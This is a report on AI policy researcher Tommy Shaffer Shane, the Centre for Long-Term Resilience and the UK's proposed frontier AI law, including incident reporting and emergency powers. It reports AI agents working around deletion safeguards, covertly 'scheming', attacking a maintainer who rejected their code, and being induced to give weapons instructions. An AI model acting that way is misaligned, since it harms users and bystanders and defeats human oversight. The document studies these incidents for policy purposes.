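# Tommy Shaffer Shane and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on the UK's proposed frontier AI law

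## Who Tommy Shaffer Shane is and what law Labour promised

Tommy Shaffer Shane is an AI policy researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that advises government on extreme risks. CLTR has pressed for a UK law on frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. Labour promised such a law in 2024, first in its election manifesto and then, in less specific terms, in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament. By early December 2026, ministers had not published a bill.

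The frontier AI bill had a fairly narrow aim. British regulators already oversee many of the organisations that use AI, and the bill would have placed binding legal duties on the developers of the most powerful models, with consequences for any company that did not meet them.

### From disinformation to AI incidents

Shaffer Shane worked on disinformation before he moved into AI policy. He was Head of Policy at First Draft, a non-profit that worked to counter disinformation, and then joined the UK government, where he led the building of a £10 million platform that used AI models to analyse false material online, according to his older staff page, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Tommy Shaffer Shane*. He also belongs to the AI Leadership Forum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A fuller biography, CNAS's *Tommy Shaffer Shane*, places the £10 million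 programme at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy when Labour made its promise and would later be responsible for the bill. At DSIT he also assessed the "epistemic" risks of frontier AI, roughly the ways it could damage people's ability to work out what is true, and developed policy responses to them.

He had moved to CLTR by February 2024, when he co-signed its main statement on frontier AI legislation. The staff page gives his title as AI Policy Manager. The CNAS biography lists him as Senior Policy Manager and says he leads the AI unit's work on extreme risks. He also continued to write about disinformation, his earlier subject, and CLTR published his policy paper *The near-term impact of AI on disinformation* under his name alone.

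The latest first-hand evidence that Shaffer Shane holds the CLTR post is from April 2026. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists all three as affiliated with CLTR and him as the corresponding author, with a CLTR email address. It is uncertain whether he was still there in December 2026.

That paper is close to the subject of his doctorate at King's College London, which both biographies present as still under way. The doctorate concerns AI incidents (cases where an AI system fails or someone misuses it) and how to monitor and act on them. In the 2026 paper, Shaffer Shane and his two co-authors looked outside the laboratory for one kind of incident, "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or users intend. Laboratory tests had already produced such behaviour, but critics objected that the test scenarios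 were artificial and sometimes nudged the model towards misbehaving.

The researchers collected posts on X that contained both AI terms and terms related to scheming, along with a screenshot or a link to a shared chat. After a first screening, they scored each report against a nine-point rubric, kept those with five points or more and merged duplicates. This left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, drawn from more than 183,420 transcripts. In some, coding agents worked around safeguards meant to stop them deleting files, and users lost important work. The researchers found no catastrophic case.

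Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The smaller rise in discussion helps to rule out that people were simply talking about the subject more. It does less to rule out that more people were running AI agents, since more users would post more failures even if the models behaved no worse. Screenshots are also easier to fake than shared chat links. The paper is good evidence that these behaviours occur in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence of how fast they are spreading.

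### CLTR's links with government

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has its office in Whitehall, among the government ministries. Its *About* page defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach, such as engineered pandemics, major accidents from AI in critical infrastructure and the gradual handover of important decisions to AI. Its founders complained that day-to-day politics crowds out long-term problems. CLTR lists several influences, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful problems to work on. It calls itself independent and non-partisan, and offers government the "extra hands" it needs.

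The most detailed account of CLTR's advice to government is in an appendix to *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, the February 2024 statement that Jess Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson wrote for CLTR. They report that CLTR had advised senior policymakers on possible legislation for frontier models since late 2022. It had helped make the case for a law and worked on difficult details, such as which models a law should cover and how to treat open-source releases. For some months Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, had also spent one day a week on secondment to DSIT as an expert adviser, particularly to the teams working on AI regulation. She had previously held research posts at two Cambridge centres that study the future of AI and existential risk, according to *Dr Jess Whittlestone*, her profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP).

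On 24 January 2024, about two weeks before the government published its updated plans for AI regulation, CLTR and DSIT also brought academics and civil society groups together to give the Secretary of State their views on those plans. The guests included senior people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

The relationship continued after the change of government. A March 2026 copy of CLTR's home page, in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, still lists "facilitating expert placements into government" among its services. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing body, paid for CLTR's study of scheming incidents, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's trade press report *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions*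 (2026).

That money is relevant because CLTR has argued for giving AISI legal powers. But CLTR had taken that position by February 2024, two years before the study appeared, so this particular grant cannot explain it. The links do not show that CLTR changed any minister's mind, but they do show that it had access to officials. Before the bill was held up, officials had heard the case for it in some detail from someone who sat with them once a week.

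### Sector regulators and an institute without powers

The law was meant to fill a gap in an approach that previous governments had chosen deliberately. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this approach to the late 2010s, when ministers and parliamentary committees were mostly worried about bias, privacy and opaque algorithms. Ministers preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, each within its own field. Boris Johnson's government later branded this "pro-innovation", and by 2022 it had become a strategy in which regulators would govern the uses of AI with a light touch and nobody would regulate the underlying technology directly.

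A bank might build a customer assistant on a model it rents from an American company. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank and can ask how it checks what the assistant tells customers. If the assistant mishandles personal data, that also concerns the Information Commissioner's Office. Neither regulator has obvious authority over how the American company tested the model for dangers such as its ability to help someone plan a cyberattack. That danger isn't specific to banking, and it exists before any bank signs a contract.

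The government's 2021 AI strategy admitted that separate regulators might contradict one another or overlap, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Four of them had set up a joint forum in 2020 to coordinate on digital matters. But coordination among the regulators of AI's users still leaves out the developer, as Whittlestone and colleagues argued in 2024. They agreed that existing regulators were best placed to judge most uses of AI, and welcomed £10 million of new government money for them. However, they thought the approach would fail for highly capable general-purpose models, because sector regulators would struggle to reach the companies responsible. Compliance could then fall to smaller firms further down the chain, which did not build the model and may have little ability to fix it.

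ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the gap harder to ignore. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test frontier models and monitor their risks, but it did not regulate their development. AISI's access to models depended on voluntary commitments by AI companies, which no law enforces. In 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. One peer complained in the Lords in January 2026 that the new name muddled two distinct concepts and said that voluntary approaches were failing, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

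AISI's record suggests that a body without powers can still find out a good deal. It has roughly 100 staff, some of them from the intelligence agencies. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and have induced models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. These details come from a New York Times article of May 2026, reprinted by News Times as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

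Another reprint of the same article, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), describes AISI's limits. AISI has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. It shares much of its research only with selected recipients. Because it has no regulatory power, AISI can report a dangerous flaw to the developer but cannot order a repair or delay a release. Companies have promised to cooperate, but no law requires them to.

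The Conservatives left open the possibility of legislation, under conditions listed in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Ministers would act if they had decided that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, found targeted measures to replace them, lost confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. The law firm treated this as a way of putting the matter off. Whittlestone and colleagues similarly objected that the conditions were so broad that nobody could tell when the government had met them.

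A parliamentary committee reached a cautious version of the same view before the 2024 election. In *Governance of AI*, it asked the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. The committee focused much of its attention on whether the regulators had enough powers, coordination and money to do their existing jobs.

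### What Labour promised in 2024

Labour went further than the committee. Its manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and did not make this conditional on voluntary commitments failing first. The same sentence, quoted in full in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025), also promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The article is an opinion piece by Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney, who wanted the government to get on with the bill.

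The wording would have excluded a hospital that used an AI system to read scans, as well as nearly every British start-up. In *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a note from the law firm Bird & Bird, Deniston, Edwards and Bond contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which has a far broader scope. The manifesto didn't say what the companies would have to do, only that the regulation would be binding.

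Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the July 2024 election, had been more specific while still in opposition. In February 2024, according to Deniston and colleagues, he said that a Labour government would bring in a statutory code with several parts:

- Companies would have to tell the government if they planned to develop AI systems above a certain level of capability.
- They would have to carry out safety tests, with independent oversight.
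- They would have to share their test data with the government.

In another statement, Kyle said Labour would put the voluntary codes that then covered frontier AI on a "statutory footing" (a basis in an Act of Parliament) and would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data". Olney quotes the statement in her September 2025 article and dates it only to about a year earlier.

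The two statements have a similar aim, but they may describe different duties. If companies only shared test data with the government, the public might learn nothing new. To "release" safety data might mean publishing it, which would let outside researchers check a company's claims but could also expose commercial secrets or dangerous technical detail. In the quoted remarks, Kyle did not say who would receive the data, and he did not mention penalties or any power to stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests. On a strict reading, he promised that the government would see the evidence but left open what it could do if that evidence was alarming.

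In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" so that developers of the most powerful models had to meet certain requirements. This had the same target as the manifesto but was a weaker commitment, because the manifesto had said Labour would introduce binding regulation. Press reports had led people to expect a named AI bill, but Deniston and colleagues noted that none of the many bills proposed in the speech was an AI bill. The background briefing notes did not explain what the requirements would be. The lawyers thought Kyle's February proposals could form part of them, and guessed that the new government might not have had time to work out the details.

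The promised law would have added to the sector-by-sector approach rather than replaced it, and ministers continued to defend that approach. On 4 June 2026, a minister told the Lords that the government still wanted most AI systems to be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026). "Most" leaves room for the exception Labour had set out in 2024, which was frontier AI.

Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson published CLTR's main text on a frontier AI law in February 2024, in reply to the Conservative government's update on AI regulation. That government had not yet decided to legislate, and Labour's manifesto was about four months away and the King's Speech five, so the text does not assess the law Labour went on to promise. Some of its demands, including mandatory reporting by frontier companies and a statutory footing for AISI's access to models, resemble what Kyle proposed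 that same month, though this does not show that either side borrowed from the other. CLTR addressed Labour's bill directly in a later report and wanted it to include emergency powers over AI companies, according to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

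## What duties CLTR wanted on developers, and what legal powers for AISI

In the February 2024 post that Shaffer Shane wrote with Jess Whittlestone and Ben Robinson, they asked for four main duties on frontier AI companies. These are joint demands, and nothing in the text marks any of them as his in particular. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted companies to:

- report any training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a set threshold
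- update the government regularly on how they assess risks
- give outsiders more information about their models and more access to them, with a legal basis for AISI's own access
- follow best practice that the government would set and then make compulsory.

They believed that experts broadly agreed on the first three, but the agreement may have been looser than that. Seven months later, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper by academics and policy staff, backed binding reporting duties in one chapter but left open in another what binding requirements, if any, developers should face.

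Under the fourth duty, developers would have had to follow safety rules written by the government instead of writing their own. Whittlestone and colleagues complained that the UK tended to ask companies what safe development looks like instead of telling them. They wanted the government to set out an authoritative view by the AI summit in France, then due in January 2025, and to commit to turning it into legal requirements. That view would have covered methods for finding and reducing particular risks, as well as corporate governance, meaning who inside a company answers for whether staff follow those methods.

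The government may not have known enough to write such rules. The Tony Blair Institute thought widely accepted safety standards had yet to emerge, and warned ministers against copying companies' existing promises into an Act. At the Seoul summit in 2024, for example, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to say what they would do if a model exceeded them. A court would struggle to enforce such a promise if each company decides for itself what is intolerable. The institute proposed an Act that sets out principles and leaves the technical detail to departments, regulators and expert bodies. CLTR's proposal could work the same way, with the Act giving legal force to guidance that officials can revise.

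### Why promises and sector regulators were not enough

One of the two reasons Whittlestone and colleagues gave for replacing voluntary commitments with binding duties was that voluntary agreements may break down over time. There was some early evidence of this. According to Computer Weekly, MPs raised concerns before the 2024 election about Politico reports that AISI could not get some developers' models for pre-release testing, although companies had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But the arrangement did not collapse, and AISI has since tested many leading models without any legal power to demand them.

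Their second reason was that voluntary agreements could make the government too deferential to the companies it most needs to challenge. AISI needs a company's goodwill for its next model as well as the current one, and a harsh public finding could damage that goodwill. This is an argument about incentives, and the post contains no example of AISI softening a finding, though one would be hard to spot from outside.

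CLTR did not object to sector regulators as such. In an earlier reply to the government, *Response to “Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI”*, Whittlestone agreed that the risks of an AI system often depend heavily on its context, which favours regulators who know their own field. But a regulator's powers usually extend only to the businesses it supervises, so they don't cover the developer of a general-purpose model.

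More money for the regulators would not change that. The Tony Blair Institute suggested that AISI could tell sector regulators what it learns about a model, so that they could ask better questions of the firms using it. This would be only a partial remedy, because the developer would still have no supervisor of its own.

### Which companies and models to cover

Whittlestone and colleagues called the scope of the law one of the key issues to settle before legislating. They did not propose a threshold. They wanted the government to publish its current thinking so that outside experts could respond, and to work out a process for changing the threshold as AI changed.

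By September 2024 there were several existing thresholds to copy, which the Tony Blair Institute compared. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps in training. A US executive order of the time set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A California bill, SB 1047, used a training cost of $100 million.

All three measure how much effort went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. If better chips and methods cut the cost of training a given model from $100 million to $30 million, it would fall outside a law with a $100 million threshold, even though its abilities were the same. A fixed compute threshold can have the opposite problem, covering more and more ordinary developers as computing gets cheaper. The Tony Blair Institute therefore expected the law to need a combination of measures, updated over time,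 and wanted the numbers kept out of the Act. The drawback is that Parliament would vote on the law without knowing exactly whom it would cover.

Whittlestone and colleagues asked the government to consider whether "narrow" models in high-risk fields such as biotechnology also needed closer scrutiny. CLTR's AI and biosecurity staff had already worked with officials on how to govern narrow but highly capable biological tools. Such a tool might help its user design something dangerous, yet be far too small to meet a threshold meant for general-purpose models. Covering these tools would probably require a separate test based on what a model can do, and the law could then apply to university laboratories and small biotech firms. That would be hard to reconcile with Labour's promise to regulate only a "handful of companies", and with the Tony Blair Institute's advice to initially exempt developers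 with few resources.

Whittlestone and colleagues also accepted that regulation might entrench the largest AI companies, and were most concerned about rules on how companies release models. A company with a large legal and safety team can absorb a long approval process more easily than a new competitor can. Open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model, makes the trade-off harder because it spreads the technology beyond a few firms, but the developer can't take the model back if people misuse it. Whittlestone and colleagues said there was no simple answer and asked DSIT to work through the trade-offs with the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law.

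Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) later suggested, in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, offering free evaluations and safety certificates to developers that release their models openly. This would reduce the problem slightly by lowering the cost of taking part, but a developer that expected to fail the evaluation would have little reason to ask for one.

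### A hypothetical refusal

A hypothetical case helps show what the proposed duties would change. An American company finishes a training run well above the legal threshold and plans to release the model in six weeks, in Britain and elsewhere. AISI asks to test the model first, but the company declines, saying its own staff have already tested it.

| | Under voluntary commitments | Under the duties CLTR proposed |
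|---|---|---|
| The training run | AISI knows what the company chooses to tell it | The company has to report the run |
| The risk assessment | The company can share it, summarise it or keep it private | The company has to update the government regularly |
| Testing | AISI can ask again, or wait and test the public version | AISI has a legal right of access, and a refusal breaks the law |
| An alarming result | AISI can warn the company and ministers | AISI can do the same, but needs some further rule or power to stop the release |

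As the last row shows, Whittlestone and colleagues did not ask for a general power to block a release, so a company could give AISI access to a model, be told it was dangerous and release it anyway. Compulsory best practice might forbid that, depending on what the government wrote into it. CLTR's later proposals for emergency powers address this more directly.

The post also leaves open when AISI's access would begin and how deep it would go. A right to test a model on the day of its release would be of little use here, and querying the model as a customer does would not always be enough. The Tony Blair Institute pointed out that some evaluations may need the training data or the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Companies worry about leaks and espionage, and if Britain demanded such access, other governments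 might too. The institute therefore wanted clear reasons for each deeper level of access.

### Whether AISI should become a regulator

People often ask for AISI to be put "on a statutory footing", which can mean quite different things. An Act could simply establish AISI and define its job, so that a minister could not close or redirect it at will. It could also give AISI a right to examine companies' models, or make it a regulator that can set rules and punish companies that break them.

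In its reply to the parliamentary committee that had examined AI governance, the Labour government promised to give AISI a statutory footing to strengthen its *voluntary* work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Companies could still refuse AISI access after such an Act passed. CLTR had asked for a legal basis for that access.

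The campaign group ControlAI proposes making AISI an independent regulator under DSIT that would enforce safety standards for frontier models. It also says in its briefing that the government has already promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one, in the response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan (Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations for AI-led growth, published in January 2025). But a statutory body need not be a regulator, and a promise to support voluntary cooperation does not commit the government to enforcement.

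The Tony Blair Institute argued against making AISI a regulator. It said AISI's influence comes from its technical reputation and its good working relationship with companies, and that both would suffer if AISI could also punish those companies. It compared AISI to America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. The Tony Blair Institute proposed making AISI an arm's-length body, publicly funded but with limited political control. AISI would develop tests, promote common standards abroad and support outside assessors, but would not carry out every evaluation itself.

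The institute argued that independence would need to be real. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government AI body that was supposed to become independent but never did, and said this had made the centre less effective.

CLTR wanted AISI to monitor compliance and report on it publicly, but not to enforce the law. Existing regulators would enforce it where their powers allowed. In the meantime, ministers might impose penalties using AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political interference. A new frontier AI regulator might follow.

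If an AISI report can lead to a fine from a minister, a company has much the same reason to be guarded with AISI as with a regulator, even though the roles are separate. Splitting them would still spare researchers from running investigations and defending penalties in court. The paper's listed contributors included senior people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which have an interest in the proposal because such a regulator might oversee them. According to the paper, contributing did not mean endorsing every point.

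Robinson, who co-signed the February 2024 post, is on the same list of contributors, under the same disclaimer. That is the closest thing to a CLTR position on whether AISI should become a regulator, as neither CLTR nor Shaffer Shane appears to have addressed this publicly. Making AISI a regulator might ease their worry about deference, but a legal right of access, which another body could enforce, would also reduce AISI's dependence on goodwill. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* describes a similar proposal, for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for public release.

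### The risk of losing access to foreign models

Any of these schemes would depend on foreign companies complying, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledged this but still called for new laws.

On 5 December 2026 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before release, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, centred his case against legislation on the danger of taking a legal step and finding that Britain had "lost access to the frontier models", as he told the BBC (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He applied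 the same argument to compulsory independent testing, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*. The argument therefore counts against a right of access for AISI as well as against laws meant to slow AI down.

The argument is most persuasive on security. According to Constantin, AISI found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. If criminals and hostile states can get tools like these while British defenders cannot, a law meant to protect the country could make it less safe. The economic cost could also be widespread, since many British organisations rent their AI from abroad through subscriptions and cloud services, as Business Quarter noted.

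Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is a good answer to Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law, since Britain can put conditions on what a company sells in the country without having authority over its laboratory in California. It is a weaker answer to the fear of losing access, because a company that dislikes the terms can choose not to sell. Conditions on sales would also do little about models that a foreign developer uses only internally or that people in Britain download for free.

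Whether companies would leave depends on what the law requires. Reporting a training run takes little effort, and a legal duty to let AISI test models would change little for a company that already does. A rule that could delay a worldwide launch, or force a company to hand over its weights, would give it a much stronger reason to stay away. Reynolds's warning is more plausible for those requirements than for most of what CLTR proposed in 2024.

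Direct evidence is scarce. Faisal's account of the interview contains no example of a company threatening to withdraw. A week earlier, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told MPs that some people in the AI industry thought intervention was needed (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), but he was talking about global guardrails. A company can favour those while objecting to a separate British law.

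Officials also fear that AISI could lose early access to American tools if the government creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. A legal right to access could replace some of what companies now give voluntarily, but only for companies that stay in the British market and only for the kinds of access the law describes. The fear also lends some support to CLTR's point about deference. If officials hesitate to regulate companies because those companies might stop cooperating, the voluntary arrangement is already influencing what the government feels able to do.

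Dependence on foreign models can also be a reason to regulate them. The Substack writer oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, compares AI companies to banks before 2008. Light regulation of the banks looked good for growth until it became clear how much risk they had taken on. On this view, the more Britain's economy and public services rely on a few foreign products, the more it needs those products to meet minimum standards. Dependence strengthens the case for standards but gives Britain no extra bargaining power to impose them.

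A carefully drafted law could reduce the risk of companies leaving. Caputo and colleagues proposed that Britain rely on credible safety assurances from foreign authorities where it could, and keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. Their proposed law would apply to foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. They also hoped for a "London Effect", in which British rules shape what companies do elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute was less optimistic about Britain's influence. It thought fines had limited effect on companies' behaviour and that Britain alone could not easily block a release worldwide, though it still wanted enforcement powers in the bill.

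The institute also suggested that Britain should not repeat safety tests already done in another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. That would give companies one less reason to avoid Britain, but it would only help if the other country's government had tested the model properly.

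## Incident reporting and powers to act in an emergency

The duties in the February 2024 post mostly concern what developers tell the government while they build and release a model. The post gives less detail on how officials would learn of failures once people are using the model. Shaffer Shane proposed a system for this in *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 policy paper that CLTR published under his name alone.

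Under incident reporting, people report failures and misuse of AI to an authority, which records them, investigates and learns from them. Aviation and medicine already work this way. Shaffer Shane thought a British system for AI would have three functions:

- **Monitoring.** Reports would show how AI causes harm in ordinary use, so that the government could correct its approach to regulation.
- **Response and investigation.** An authority could coordinate the response to a major incident, then look for root causes and pass the lessons on to other sectors.
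- **Early warning.** Small incidents can point to larger harms to come, and AISI and the government's Central AI Risk Function could use them in their risk assessments.

Some sector regulators would collect incident reports anyway, but Shaffer Shane expected them to miss the new kinds of harm from frontier AI. He named four kinds of incident that DSIT would not find out about. Whether DSIT could learn of them without a new Act depends mostly on who holds the information.

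| Incidents DSIT would miss | Who would probably know first | Would DSIT need a new Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of highly capable general models, such as discrimination or agents that act against instructions | The developer and the businesses using the model | Yes, to get the developer's internal records |
| Failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits | The department concerned | No, ministers can tell departments to report |
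| Misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons | The developer, if it monitors its users | Yes, unless the developer volunteers the information |
| Harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists | Users and their families | Not for reports from the public, but yes for the company's records |

Ministers could have taken all three of the paper's immediate steps without legislation. The first was to create a system for the government to report incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithms. The second was to ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were. The third was for DSIT to build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

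DSIT would not have learned much from these steps about what happens inside AI companies. A developer that found someone using its model to plan an attack could still keep the discovery to itself. Only a binding duty to report would change that, and CLTR asked for one in 2025.

### What a count of news reports can show

The paper opens with a count of more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. Shaffer Shane credits the count to "news outlets" and does not name a database in his summary. The count shows that there were incidents to collect, but it is a poor guide to how often AI fails or whether failures are increasing, because it also depends on what journalists choose to cover.

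The OECD's incident monitor relies heavily on news reports. In August 2026 it filed press coverage of more than 300 separate cases as a single incident (OECD, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, 2026). It had done the same in March with coverage of CLTR's study of almost 700 cases. The monitor can therefore record fewer incidents for a thousand small failures than for one story that several newspapers frame differently.

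Databases also use different definitions of an incident. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added 148 entries between May and July 2026, bringing its numbering to 1,618. That is less than a sixth of the total Shaffer Shane had cited two years earlier. AI did not become safer in between, so the difference must come largely from how people find and count incidents.

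A reporting law would need a firmer definition of an incident, so that companies would know when they had broken the law. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count as incidents events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Their framework for designing a reporting system has seven dimensions, including the policy goal. The goal should probably come first, because a system meant to trigger an emergency response needs a few urgent reports, while one meant to teach engineers what goes wrong needs many more, which can arrive later.

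### Emergency powers in the 2025 report

A government that hears about an incident may still be unable to respond. The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on AI emergencies, summarises this as "reporting is not response". CLTR's *Preparing for AI security incidents* addresses this problem. It was published on 30 September 2025, according to a copy of CLTR's AI page in Longterm Wiki's *AI*. TIME, which saw the report before publication, names Shaffer Shane as its author. Burges Salmon refers to "the authors", so he may have had co-authors.

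CLTR timed the report for Labour's annual conference and made 34 proposals for the AI bill. The report found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis, such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Shaffer Shane told TIME that officials might need action within hours but find that the levers they pulled were "not really attached to anything". He objected to relying on laws that were 20 or 50 years old and not written with AI in mind.

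The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. But officials would have to draft rules for AI companies during the crisis, and could not be sure that a company with its staff and servers in America would obey them. A power designed for AI emergencies would at least let officials and companies know in advance what the government could order.

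CLTR modelled its framework on the UK's approach to biological security and gave it four objectives. To anticipate threats from frontier AI, the government would obtain information about them. To prevent them, government and companies would manage risks proportionately. Preparation would involve regular tests of a "whole of society" response, with leading AI companies taking part. To respond to an emergency, ministers would have strong legal powers to make companies act quickly.

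The comparison with biology fits models that anyone can download better than models that a company runs on its own servers. Unlike a virus, a model on a company's servers can be switched off, so an order to that company might end the danger.

The response powers would let the government obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. CLTR also wanted a duty on companies to report serious incidents. Together these measures would partly make up for the lack of a general power to stop a release in the 2024 proposals. Ministers could cut off British users' access to a model in an emergency.

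Doing so could itself cause serious disruption. A bank might be using the same model to answer customers that a hospital uses to help run its software, and neither would have much time to replace it. This is a good reason to run the exercises CLTR proposed, since officials would otherwise discover these dependencies during the crisis.

Some MPs have backed a different power. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk. That might stop a model running in Britain, but it wouldn't affect one running abroad. An order restricting access would cover foreign models too, provided the company complied. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by September 2026 ministers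 were exploring a power of that kind for serious national security risks.

TIME summarised CLTR's approach as leaving the models alone and getting ready for the consequences. This slightly overstates it, because prevention was one of the four objectives. But Shaffer Shane told the magazine that emergency preparedness meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". Emergency preparedness is a more modest aim than compulsory best practice, which he had co-signed a request for in February 2024. It may also be easier to legislate for, because companies have less reason to leave Britain over a power that ministers might never use than over rules that apply to every release.

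Emergency powers work only if there is time to use them. They could help with an attack that unfolds over several days, but would do little once a model had given someone working instructions for a weapon.

Part of the case for these powers rests on the risk of loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had argued for emergency protocols specifically for this risk in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, the risk will become significant. CLTR's proposals do not depend on who is right, because the same powers would apply if a person used AI to attack a power grid.

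### CLTR's own count of incidents

While the bill was delayed, CLTR began to collect incidents itself. Its Loss of Control Observatory collected the 698 cases from X described earlier and reported them in the April 2026 paper, on which Shaffer Shane is the first author. The project needs neither legal powers nor help from AI companies. It resembles the pilot database he asked DSIT for in 2024, except that CLTR runs it, with government funding.

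Most of the 698 cases were fairly weak or minor. About three quarters received five points out of nine, the lowest score that counted, and none received nine. The only case to score eight involved an AI agent that offered code to a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The owner later released the agent's instructions, which contained no request for anything like that.

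An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the posts. To check its scores, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts score 52 posts and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their joint score at 0.77, so it scored the posts about as well as they did. The test could not establish whether a post was true, or whether an agent that deleted the wrong files was pursuing a different goal or had misunderstood.

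The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The April paper had already counted 319 between 9 February and 12 March, so if the method stayed the same, incidents fell in the spring and then returned to roughly their earlier level. More worryingly, the observatory classed a growing share of cases as severe, although most had not caused significant harm.

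Under-reporting is a serious problem for any such count. Someone has to notice the behaviour, realise that it matters and post about it on X, and most of those who did so in 2026 were software developers. Many professionals cannot share what they see because their employers require confidentiality. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Individual reports may be wrong, but a sudden cluster shows the regulator where to look. The comparison is fair for spotting new problems, but not for measuring how common they are. For that, researchers would need to know how many times people used the models without incident, and only the companies have that information.

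Eastern Eye reports that researchers now want a law requiring AI companies to monitor for and report serious loss-of-control incidents, along with emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. Both demands fit the 2025 report, but the newspaper does not attribute them to Shaffer Shane. It cites him, as a senior policy manager at CLTR, only as saying that it is a mistake to think such behaviour happens just in tests. The duty to monitor is important because, without it, a company required to report whatever it found would have a reason to look less.

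### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

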